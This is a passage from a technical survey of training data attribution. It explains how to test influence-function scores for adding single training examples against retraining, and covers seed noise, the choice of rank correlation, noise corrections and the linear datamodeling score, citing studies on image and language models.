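For B and C, the first ratio is 1.25 and the second is 2.5, so B and C swap places. A pool drawn from the same source as the training data will have few such pairs if examples greatly outnumber parameters, but one that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have many. Good results from a removal test on the existing training set would not reveal this.

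One experiment by Rubinstein and Hopkins comes close to testing the addition of a point. They took a classifier of trucks and cars, added a test image to its training set with the wrong label, and retrained. They estimated how much removing the image would change the model's output for it. The standard estimate was far too small, and the rescaled one was much closer. But both estimates start from the model that has already learned the wrong label, whereas an add-one-in score would start from the clean model. The Newton step handles an image poorly when the starting model confidently misclassifies it.

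Oyarhoseini and colleagues added points and refitted the model behind leaderboards that rank language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. This was the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression with one skill parameter per language model. Guided by influence scores, the researchers needed to add nine votes to change the top language model on a leaderboard with 57,477 votes, compared with removing five. On three of their seven datasets, adding up to 5% more votes didn't change the leader. The results show that the scores can find additions that matter in a setting where a single vote has little leverage, but they don't show how closely each predicted change matched the change after refitting.

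For linear and logistic models, the leverage correction takes little extra computation. Each candidate needs one more product of the inverse Hessian with its input vector, and with a few thousand features a computer can factorise the Hessian once and reuse the factorisation for the whole pool. Even without correcting the scores, the spread of $1+\tilde h$ across the pool shows whether the first-order ranking may be wrong, before any retraining.

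## Running the retraining that scores are checked against

Checking add-one-in scores requires the true effects of at least some candidates, which can only be measured by adding each candidate separately and retraining. These measured loss changes are the retraining reference. For a regression with a single optimum, the reference is exact because the same data always produce the same model. A neural network trained twice on the same data usually gets different weights and a different validation loss, and the difference in loss is often larger than the effect of one extra example. A low correlation between scores and measured effects can therefore come from errors in the scores or from noise in the measurements.

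The designs of published removal experiments also work for additions with a few changes, mainly in how the new example enters the training run.

### An addition test in order

1. Hold out a pool of labelled candidates that overlaps with neither the training set nor the validation set. Pick the candidates for retraining at random, before computing any scores. Picking the highest-scoring candidates tests only the top of the ranking, where the scores may be unusually good or bad.
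2. Train the base model on the training set. For a network, do this with several seeds; a seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.
3. Score the chosen candidates at each base model and average the scores over the seeds. Settle the damping at this point, because tuning it against the measured effects would make the scores look better than they are.
4. Add one candidate to the training set and retrain. Retraining from scratch matches the definition of the add-one-in effect. Restarting from the trained weights takes far less computation but reaches only models near the current one.
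5. Subtract the base model's validation loss from the retrained model's, and average the difference over the seeds. Take the candidate out again before adding the next.

Step 4 leaves open which batch the candidate goes in. Suppose the training set has 1,024 examples and the network trains on eight at a time. Appending a candidate to the file creates a 129th batch in every epoch (one pass over the data) that contains only the candidate. The network then takes an extra step per epoch, in which the candidate has eight times the weight of an ordinary example. Inserting the candidate into an existing batch, which grows from eight examples to nine, avoids both problems. If the software averages the loss over all nine, the other eight examples lose a little weight in that step. Dividing the summed loss by eight instead keeps their weight unchanged and gives the candidate the same weight as each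 of them, which is the weighting the score is based on.

An addition test can also insert every candidate at the same position in the training order, so that no candidate benefits from coming late in training. A removal test can't do this, because each training example already has its own position. Changing the insertion position from seed to seed keeps the results from depending on a single position.

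With a fixed number of epochs, adding data can also add training steps, and a network that is still improving reaches a lower loss from the extra steps alone. Every candidate then looks more helpful than it is. If the extra steps lower the loss equally for all candidates, the ranking stays the same, but a harmful candidate may appear helpful. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) kept the number of steps constant however much data they removed. In *LoRIF*, which compresses stored gradients so that influence scores can be computed for large language models, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the number of epochs when they removed up to a quarter of a text corpus. They warn that their comparisons with the full-data model include the effect of shorter training.

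### Why one point disappears in seed noise

In a training set of $n$ points, a candidate has a weight of $1/n$ in the training loss, so its effect shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, point out that one example has a weight of about 0.0066 in Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, but only about 0.000016 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A new seed, by contrast, changes all the initial model weights and the contents of every batch, and the effect of these changes does not shrink as $1/n$.

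Suppose the validation loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, and adding a typical candidate changes it by 0.001. If we compare one retrained model with one base model, using independent seeds, the difference has a standard error of about 0.014, or 14 times the effect. Averaging over $R$ pairs of runs divides this by $\sqrt R$. Reducing the error to half the size of the effect would take 800 pairs for each candidate.

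Shared seeds can reduce the number enormously. The base and retrained models then start from the same weights and process the same batches, apart from the candidate. If their losses have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho=0.99$, eight pairs are enough in the example above. Sharing seeds reduces the noise without changing the expected difference. But if one extra example early in training leads the two runs to quite different weights, $\rho$ falls and the test again needs many runs.

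When the aim is only to rank candidates, noise in the base model does less harm than noise in the retrained models. The same average base loss is subtracted for every candidate, so an error in it shifts all the measured effects by the same amount. That error does matter for deciding which candidates help and which hurt.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured how much averaging a single-point test can need. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from eight inputs, then retrained it without one example at a time. They compared the retrained network's output on a fixed query with a prediction from unrolled differentiation, which traces how a change in one example's weight would carry through every step of training. With single runs, the correlation across removed examples was close to zero. It rose as they averaged over more seeds and approached 90% with hundreds of them.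 The original and retrained models had independent seeds, so sharing seeds is not essential if one can average over enough runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy but not broken. Their experiment shows that an accurate method can still have a correlation near zero in these tests. It is weaker evidence for influence functions because it used unrolled differentiation, which follows the actual training run and, unlike influence functions, does not assume that the network has reached an optimum. In a separate experiment on the same concrete data, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training, so the methods may differ little for a network of this kind.

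The lesson about noise applies fully to additions, because an addition test compares the same two groups of models in the opposite order. It is less certain that the accuracy of the predictions carries over, since the scores start from different models.

### A design with 2,550 training runs

Li and colleagues ran a single-point test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models each missing a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of $50\times(1+50)=2{,}550$ runs.

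Within each seed, all 51 models had the same initial weights, example order and division into batches. When a sequence was left out, its batch shrank from eight sequences to seven and the later batches stayed the same. Every run therefore had 384 steps over three epochs. The researchers also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and made the computation deterministic.

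The LoRIF paper measured every model's loss on 487 validation passages, each treated as a separate query. For each query, it averaged each removed sequence's loss change over the 50 seeds and ranked the sequences by that average. It also averaged the influence scores over the 50 full-data models. LoRIF, the paper's own method, had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408). LoGRA, an earlier method that stores larger gradient summaries, reached 0.365 (interval 0.353 to 0.377).

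The intervals are narrow because they account only for variation in the choice of queries. Li and colleagues resampled the 487 query passages but kept the 50 removed sequences and the 50 seeds fixed, so removing a different set of sequences could change both correlations by more than the intervals suggest. A test against the average validation loss would have only one ranking of 50 candidates, so its correlation would be much less certain.

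A correlation of 0.4 also doesn't show how much of the disagreement is due to the scores, because fifty seeds may not have removed all the noise, and leftover noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect score. Splitting the seeds is one way to check for leftover noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), which corrects for noise in retraining tests on random subsets of the data, splits 40 seeds for an image dataset into 20 for the reference and 20 for the estimates. The same idea works for single points. If the effects averaged over 25 seeds rank the examples differently from the effects averaged over the other 25, no score can agree closely with both.

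The design depended on the small training set. The full WikiText-103 corpus has 232,585 sequences, so each one has about 227 times less weight than in the small set. If its effect shrank by the same factor and the seed noise stayed the same, an equally precise test would need some 50,000 times as many seeds. On the full corpus, Li and colleagues instead removed groups of at least 128 sequences and used three seeds. Removing the 128 highest-ranked sequences for a query raised perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error, by about 0.9 for both LoRIF and LoGRA. With ten queries, the experiment could not show which method had picked the more influential group.

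Turning the single-point design into an addition test would take the same number of runs. The 50 chosen sequences would stay outside the training set, each seed would have one base model, and the 50 retrained models would each have one batch of nine. The scores would come from the base models, which would not have trained on the chosen sequences.

### The dispute over restarting

Before researchers began averaging over dozens of seeds, they usually reduced the computation these tests required by restarting from the trained weights. Koh and Liang did this in 2017. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did the same in a much larger study of removals, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For their image networks, they deleted one training example, continued training for about 6% of the original number of steps, and recorded the change in loss on one test image.

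Basu and colleagues treated the restarted models as a sound reference after comparing this shortcut with retraining from scratch. The two procedures gave similar parameters, and the influence scores correlated about equally well with the results of either.

The scores matched this reference well for small networks and often badly for large ones. On MNIST, with networks trained using a penalty on large weights, the Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the 13-layer VGG13 reached 0.63 and ResNet-50 reached 0.36. These tests covered only the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence. In a related test on a small network, the correlations dropped sharply when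 Basu and colleagues replaced the most influential images with images from the 30th percentile of the scores, so an addition test should include ordinary candidates.

Basu and colleagues tested influence scores on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. They removed 50 images one at a time and continued training for two epochs each time. The resulting loss changes had correlations below 0.15 with the scores. When they continued training for two epochs with no image removed, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. The original model had not finished training, so the loss changes used to check the scores combined the effect of the missing image with the effect of more training. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring groups of images in datasets of this size.

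Basu and colleagues reported that correlations fell as networks became deeper or wider. Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different initial weights and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They attributed the difference to the lack of repetition and statistical testing in the earlier work. However, they also obtained low correlations for the larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

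They distrusted the restarts, arguing that nobody had shown that a restart matches full retraining for large datasets and models. When they plotted the test loss during restarts, it settled smoothly for a small Iris network but jumped sharply for an MNIST network with 128 hidden units. They interpreted the jumps as a sign that the MNIST network was leaving its original minimum, in which case an estimate based on the curvature at that minimum no longer applies.

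This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The jumps show that the restart was unstable, but they don't measure how far its result was from retraining from scratch. For an MNIST network of the same kind, predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although their sizes disagreed badly. Epifano and colleagues acknowledge they could not determine exactly where or why the procedure fails.

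Mlodozeniec and colleagues later suggested that noise could also explain the poor leave-one-out results. This is plausible for ImageNet, where Basu and colleagues saw large variation between restarts. It is less convincing for their Iris networks, which processed the whole dataset at every step and restarted from fixed weights, so random data order could not affect the comparison. One of those networks had a correlation of only 0.51 when trained without a penalty on its weights, compared with 0.97 with the penalty.

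After a short restart, a network may retain much of the effect of a deleted example, because it has already learned from it. An added example is new to the network but appears only at the end of training, often when the steps have become small. For a fair comparison, both tests need a control that continues from the same weights for the same number of steps on the unchanged data. The control removes the average effect of extra training, but not the gap between a restart and training from scratch, which is one reason networks depart from the influence formula.

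### When the average effect does not settle the order

Averaging over seeds hides how a candidate's effect varies from run to run. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical training examples that both harm a model. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average gain is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first example, since removing the second will probably make no difference. Someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second. The same choice arises between adding a candidate that helps a little in every run and adding one that occasionally helps a lot.

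Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference, and making one error rarer makes the other more common. Each example has a curve describing this trade-off. If the curves of two examples cross, which example is more influential depends on the balance between the two errors.

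Panda and colleagues use a limit theorem to rank the examples by a single number, $\mu$. When training consists of many nearly identical steps, the trade-off curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means $\mu$ apart. If the validation losses are also normally distributed, with the same spread for every candidate, ranking by $\mu$ gives the same order as ranking by average effect. The two rankings can differ when some candidates also change the spread. Panda and colleagues tested their estimate of $\mu$ mainly by using it to find mislabelled images and deliberately biased training texts, so its agreement with measured loss changes remains uncertain.

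Some evidence suggests that the choice of summary matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random subsets of the concrete data, each a tenth of the examples, and ranked the subsets by their effect on the average output and by their effect on its variance. The two rankings differed by a total of 129.7 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 20 items would differ by about 133, so a subset's effect on the average gave almost no indication of its effect on the variance. An addition test should therefore keep the loss from every seed, so that researchers can examine the spread as well as the mean.

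### Training briefly on the candidate

For the largest language models, even one retraining run takes too much compute, so researchers use a much shorter test. The tail-patch score comes from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). To compute it, researchers train the final model for one more step on a single example that an influence method has ranked highly for a query. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer to the query, averaged over the top-ranked examples. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses less compute by putting all the top-ranked examples into a single batch and taking one step for each query.

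Li and colleagues used the batch version for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They could not reproduce the original training settings, which used thousands of processors and very large batches, so they tuned the step size by hand until the step had a noticeable effect without ruining the model. Tail-patch scores from different step sizes are therefore hard to compare.

MATES, a method for selecting pretraining data (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), similarly trains the current model for one step on an individual candidate and measures the change in loss on a reference dataset. A smaller model then learns to predict these changes for the rest of the corpus. This one-step test is closer to an addition test than the tail-patch score is, because the candidates can be new to the model, whereas the tail-patch score usually takes its step on examples already in the training data.

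Both methods measure how one more training step changes the current model's loss, rather than how full retraining would change it. These two changes can have opposite signs, as in the earlier two-parameter example.

One-step tests often don't favour scores that leave out the Hessian, even though the gradient dot product predicts the effect of a single step. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues obtained a tail-patch score of 0.41% with gradient dot products and 0.55% with LoGRA, which includes a curvature correction. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* also reports higher tail-patch scores for its corrected rankings, even though its corrections reduce the scores of examples that change the model's loss broadly, which the tail-patch test does not penalise. The paper attributes the improvement to the corrections removing noise from the scores.

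Li and colleagues also checked whether the tail-patch score agrees with retraining. On GPT2-small, they measured the tail-patch scores of several influence methods and settings, and how well each predicted the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. The two measures rose together in a nearly straight line, except for a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations. This supports using the tail-patch score to choose between gradient-based methods when retraining is impossible. It doesn't show that a one-step probe ranks individual candidates by the effect of adding each one, because the comparison was between whole methods and the retrained models differed by half a dataset.

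## Measuring agreement with rank correlation

After the retraining, every tested candidate has a score and a measured loss change. Researchers usually use the Spearman correlation to summarise how well the two agree, which compares the rankings and ignores the values. The correlation depends on the quality of the scores, but also on which candidates the researchers tested, how many seeds they averaged over, and whether they measured the whole validation loss or one validation example at a time.

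### Spearman, Kendall and Pearson

To compute the Spearman correlation, rank the $m$ candidates by score and again by measured effect, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$. If there are no ties,

$$r_S=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

In the earlier one-parameter example with four candidates, B and C swap places, so each is one place out and the correlation is $1-\tfrac{12}{60}=0.8$.

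Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, five of the six pairs agree, so $\tau=0.67$. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret than Spearman's correlation because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the right order. If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.4, roughly what LoRIF reached on GPT2-small, corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.27. The scores then order about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

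The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is 0.84 for the four candidates. However, a single extreme candidate can largely determine its value. Suppose 49 candidates have scores unrelated to their effects, and the scores and effects each have a standard deviation of 1. Adding one candidate whose score and effect are both 20 raises the Pearson correlation from 0 to 0.89, but the Spearman correlation only to about 0.06.

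### What a high correlation leaves unchecked

Suppose three candidates have scores of $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$, and retraining with them changes the loss by $+0.1$, $+0.2$ and $+0.5$. The Spearman correlation is 1, even though all three candidates raise the loss and the scores predicted that all three would lower it. The Pearson correlation is still 0.96, because adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change it. Either correlation may be enough for someone who has to add one of the three and wants the least harmful, but not for someone deciding whether to add any.

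Sign agreement is the share of candidates for which the score and the measured effect have the same sign. In the one-parameter example it is four out of four, but it falls to two out of four when the validation point moves to $(1,1.1)$. The share should be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of a pool lowers the loss, calling every candidate helpful is right 90% of the time. It also makes sense to leave out candidates whose measured effect is smaller in magnitude than its standard error, since their true sign is unknown.

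Regressing the measured effects on the scores shows whether the scores are the right size. Accurate scores give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope for the four candidates is 0.34, so differences between scores are about three times as large as the corresponding differences between measured effects. The intercept can reveal an error that shifts every score equally, such as using the wrong gradient for the regularisation penalty. Noise in the scores flattens the slope. Noise in the measured effects scatters the points around the line but doesn't change the expected slope, so the slope is still informative when this noise makes the correlation low.

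The third check is overlap, the number of the $k$ candidates with the best scores that are also among the $k$ with the best measured effects. With 50 candidates and $k=5$, chance gives an average overlap of 0.5. Overlap treats a near miss the same as a bad one, so it helps to also add up the measured improvement from the $k$ candidates with the best scores. In the example, B has the best score but C has the best measured effect, so the overlap for $k=1$ is zero, even though B gives 60% of C's improvement.

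### One ranking or hundreds

The add-one-in effect is a change in the average loss over the validation set, so the matching test ranks candidates by score and by measured effect, then computes a single correlation between the two rankings. Many published tests instead compute a separate correlation for each validation example, or query, and average the results. Li and colleagues did this with 487 passages. One advantage of this approach is that scores for different queries need not be on the same scale.

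The two designs can give opposite answers. Take three candidates and two validation examples:

| Candidate | Example 1: predicted / true | Example 2: predicted / true | Total: predicted / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −11 / −9 | 9 / 10 | −2 / 1 |
| Q | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| R | 11 / 10 | −10 / −12 | 1 / −2 |

The predicted order is correct for each example separately, so the average correlation is 1, but the correlation for the total is $-1$. P and R have large effects that nearly cancel, and what remains is smaller than the prediction errors.

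The correlation on total validation loss can also be higher than the correlation averaged over queries. If a candidate affects all validation examples in much the same way and the prediction errors are independent, adding up the effects strengthens the signal and averages out the errors. One correlation therefore can't substitute for the other, and a report should state which one it gives.

### Which candidates enter the test

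The same scores can correlate very differently with true effects in different parts of a pool. Suppose that scores and true effects are jointly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.5 across the pool. The correlation would be about 0.72 among candidates from the top and bottom tenths of the scores combined, 0.21 in the middle half, and 0.23 in the top tenth alone. The prediction errors are equally large in each group, but they lower the correlation less when the scores are more spread out. Spearman correlations change in the same direction.

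Real scores may have a longer tail than a normal distribution, in which case the top group can span a wider range than the rest of the pool combined. This may be why Basu and colleagues saw correlations drop when they replaced the most influential images with images from the 30th percentile. The close agreement that Koh and Liang found for logistic regression also came from the images with the largest estimated influence, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary images.

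Selecting by measured effect has a similar result. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) repeated its comparison with leave-one-out retraining using only the pairs of training and test images whose measured effect was statistically significant. For small convolutional networks, the Spearman correlations were higher on these pairs than on all pairs. Some of the increase should come from removing noise and some from keeping mainly large effects, but the comparison can't separate the two. Even on these pairs, the influence methods correlated only weakly with retraining but strongly with one another, so agreement between two influence methods is poor evidence that either is accurate.

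A random sample avoids these distortions but needs to be large. An approximate 95% interval for a Spearman correlation is

$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r_S)\pm1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1.06}{m-3}}\Big).$$

With 50 candidates and an observed rank correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.62. With 30 candidates it runs from 0.04 to 0.67, and even with 500 it runs from 0.32 to 0.47. A test with a few dozen candidates can show that scores are better than guessing, but it will rarely show which of two decent methods is better.

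Non-significant correlations are also hard to interpret when a test uses few points. Epifano and colleagues found a significant Spearman correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, but their other results are weaker evidence against the scores if they tested few points. With 20 points, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about 60% of the time.

### How seed noise lowers the correlation

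The interval above covers only the variation from which candidates were sampled. Seed noise also pulls the expected correlation towards zero, however many candidates there are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate the size of this bias in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, using a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904.

Write each measured effect as the true effect plus noise with mean zero. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the true effects across candidates and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the noise from one training run. Averaging over $R$ independent seeds leaves a total variance of $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so it doesn't change their covariance with the measured effects. The correlation divides that covariance by the standard deviations, one of which is now too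 large. With $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$,

$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations. Vary and colleagues convert a Pearson correlation $r$ into a Spearman correlation by assuming joint normality, which gives $r_S=\tfrac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$. Under this assumption, the two correlations differ by at most about 0.02. In 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the conversion was off by less than 0.006.

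They measured $\lambda$ by retraining on random halves of three datasets. It was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The table gives the Pearson correlation that perfect scores would reach. Its last row assumes a $\lambda$ of 100 for single candidates, which matches the earlier example with a seed noise of 0.01 if the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.001.

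| Setting | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 50 seeds | 400 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, half the data | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, half the data | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, half the data | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| One candidate (assumed) | 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

A $\lambda$ of 100 may be too low. If the effects of training points add up, the outputs of models trained on random halves of $N$ points vary $N/4$ times as much as the effects of single points, so the single-point $\lambda$ should be about $N/4$ times larger. This gives a single-point $\lambda$ of about 450 for the 4,656 text chunks of WikiText-2 and about 43,000 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. These figures are rough, but they explain why an accurate score can look useless in a single-point test on a dataset of ordinary size.

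Using the same seeds for every candidate lowers $\lambda$, because noise common to all candidates doesn't affect the ranking. The WikiText-2 experiment used each seed for all the subsets, so Vary and colleagues subtracted each seed's average output before estimating the noise. If 99% of the noise variance is common to all candidates, a $\lambda$ of 100 becomes 1. Perfect scores would then reach a correlation of 0.71 with one seed and 0.94 with eight.

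### Correcting for the noise

With at least two seeds per candidate, a researcher can estimate the noise and remove its effect. Vary and colleagues average the variance between seeds over the subsets, divide it by the number of seeds $R$, and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. The difference estimates $\sigma_F^2$, which replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. The same steps work with candidates in place of subsets. Suppose the averaged effects of 100 candidates have a variance of 6, and the variance between seeds for the same candidate is 8. With two seeds, noise accounts for $8/2=4$ of the 6, leaving a variance of 2 for the true effects. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes $0.30\times\sqrt{6/2}=0.52$.

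With averaging alone, a fixed number of training runs allows more seeds or more subsets, but not both. Vary and colleagues prove an error bound that, with the best compromise, shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of runs. Their bound for the corrected estimate shrinks as the inverse square root. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many runs without the correction and 100 times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds without it.

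The correction doesn't work when noise dominates the test. With 50 candidates, two seeds and a $\lambda$ of 100, the averaged effects have a variance of 51 in units of $\sigma_F^2$, of which 50 is noise. The difference of 1 has a standard error of about 14, so the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ is useless and will often be negative. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues kept the corrected variance to at least a quarter of the observed variance, which limits the correction to a factor of two. Single-point tests still need shared seeds, many seeds or a small training set.

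A separate, smaller bias comes from having few items to rank. The sample Spearman correlation is off on average by $3(\tau-r_S)/(m+1)$, where $\tau$ and $r_S$ are the values for the whole population. For a true Spearman correlation of 0.4, it comes out about 0.035 too low with 10 candidates and less than 0.01 too low with 50. An estimator that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 removes the bias:

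$$\frac{(m+1)\,r_S-3\tau}{m-2},$$

now with the sample values of both correlations. For the four candidates A to D it gives exactly 1, although B and C are in the wrong order. It is right on average over many samples, not in each one.

The correction is useful when researchers average over many queries, because averaging shrinks random errors but not a bias that all the queries share. In Vary and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the corrected correlation needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy that the ordinary Spearman correlation reached with 96. With four subsets, the relative error was 3.2%. A test on total validation loss has only one correlation, and its sampling error is far larger than this bias.

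Many published results average over five seeds and so contain some noise. To make new results comparable with them, Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from two seeds per subset and calculated the result five seeds would have given. This took two to five times fewer training runs than using five seeds, depending on the dataset and the method.

Scores are noisy too, because they depend on the particular base model. Averaging scores over $E$ base models raises the correlation according to the same kind of formula, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict the result for a large ensemble from two members. Correcting for noise in the retraining reference gives a fairer picture of the scores, because that noise is a defect of the test. Correcting for noise in the scores would instead hide a defect that affects anyone who uses a single base model.

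### The linear datamodeling score

Because single-point effects are so hard to measure, most recent studies check scores on large groups. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of it, and train a model on each. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. If $f_q(S_j)$ is the retrained model's output on query $q$, and $s_q(z)$ is the score of training example $z$ for that query, then

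$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=r_S\Big(\big\{f_q(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in S_j}s_q(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

The final figure is the average over queries. Adding up scores is natural for influence functions because a first-order approximation treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects.

Park and colleagues suggest retraining 100 to 500 models. *dattri* (2024), a software library for comparing attribution methods, uses 50, each trained on half the data. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 small networks for each setting, trained with 50 seeds on each of 100 subsets of a dataset with only 1,617 training images.

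Subsets commonly contain half the data because two random halves differ in so many examples that the differences in output stand out from the noise. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) calculated the LDS for a range of subset sizes. The ranking of the attribution methods stayed mostly the same across sizes, but the correlation dropped sharply for every method when each subset lacked just one training point. Bae and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of measuring such a small effect, an explanation that fits the attenuation formula.

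### What the LDS says about single points

If effects add up and there is no noise, the LDS is closely related to single-point accuracy, so a high LDS is evidence about individual points. Across random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between summed scores and summed effects equals the Pearson correlation between scores and effects across individual points. Errors in individual scores don't average out in the sums, because the true effects add up in the same way.

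The LDS is mostly evidence about the points with large effects, though. In the earlier example of 50 candidates, one had a score and an effect of 20, while the other 49 had scores unrelated to their effects. If these candidates were the training set, the Spearman LDS would be about 0.75, because a subset's rank would depend largely on whether it contained the extreme point. The Spearman correlation across the individual points is still only 0.06. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a single badly calibrated outlier can also ruin the LDS, because its score enters the sum for every subset that contains it.

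The additive assumption can also make the LDS understate the accuracy of individual scores. Suppose two near-duplicates each lower the loss by 1, but together lower it by only 1.1. Each score may be exactly right, but their sum of 2 is still wrong. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much correlation can be lost this way, using methods that predict the output for a whole subset directly. One method's predictions reached a Spearman correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outputs. When the researchers reduced those predictions to additive scores, the LDS on the same subsets was 0.386.

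Most importantly for additions, the usual LDS tests large removals. The influence scores typically come from a model trained on all the data, and the retrained models lack half of it, whereas an addition test measures how the loss changes when one point is added to the full training set.

Li and colleagues evaluated methods with both the LDS and single-point retraining, which is rare. LoRIF had an LDS of 0.343 on the full WikiText-103 corpus and scored 0.397 when they removed single sequences from the small training set. It beat LoGRA on both measures. This suggests that the LDS can help to choose between methods for single points, but the evidence covers only two methods and only removals.

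### An LDS for additions

Turning the LDS into an addition test is straightforward. Keep a base set $D$ fixed, draw random groups $G_1,\dots,G_M$ of $k$ candidates from a pool that doesn't overlap with it, and train a model on each $D\cup G_j$. Then compute

$$r_S\Big(\big\{V(D\cup G_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\sum_{z\in G_j}a(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big),$$

where $a(z)$ is the add-one-in score from the model trained on $D$ alone, and $V$ is the retrained model's validation loss, averaged over seeds. All groups should have the same size. Otherwise a larger group could have both a more negative total score and a lower loss simply because it contains more data, and the correlation would reward scores that can't tell one candidate from another.

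*DsDm* (2024), a method for selecting training data for language models, comes close to this setting. Its pool is a large corpus of web text, and it assumes that each example's effect on the target loss doesn't depend on which others are chosen. It estimates these effects with four models, each trained on a random 38% of the corpus, so most of the examples are new to the model that scores them. But there is no fixed base set, and the models' training sets differ by far more than a small group of added examples.

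Testing groups takes far fewer training runs than testing single candidates. With a pool of 1,000 candidates and groups of 100, the variance of the summed true effects is about 90 times that of single effects, so a single-candidate $\lambda$ of 100 falls to about 1.1. Perfect scores would then reach a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with five seeds per group, which takes 500 training runs for 100 groups, plus the base models. Reaching about the same correlation with 100 single candidates would take 40,000 runs.

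Larger groups strengthen the signal further but make the test less like adding a single candidate. As with the ten copies of candidate A, the summed predictions for similar candidates can be far too large even when each one is only slightly off. If they are too large by a similar factor for all groups, the correlation stays high and the slope falls below 1. If some groups contain many similar candidates and others don't, the ranking also gets worse. Repeating the test with groups of 25 and 50 would show whether the slope moves towards 1 as the groups get smaller, as expected if the single-candidate scores are sound and the error comes from adding them up.

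## Why neural networks depart from the formula

The first-order formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, that the Hessian there has an inverse, and that one extra point changes the model only slightly. Regularised logistic regression satisfies the first three assumptions and usually the fourth, but a neural network can violate all four at once.

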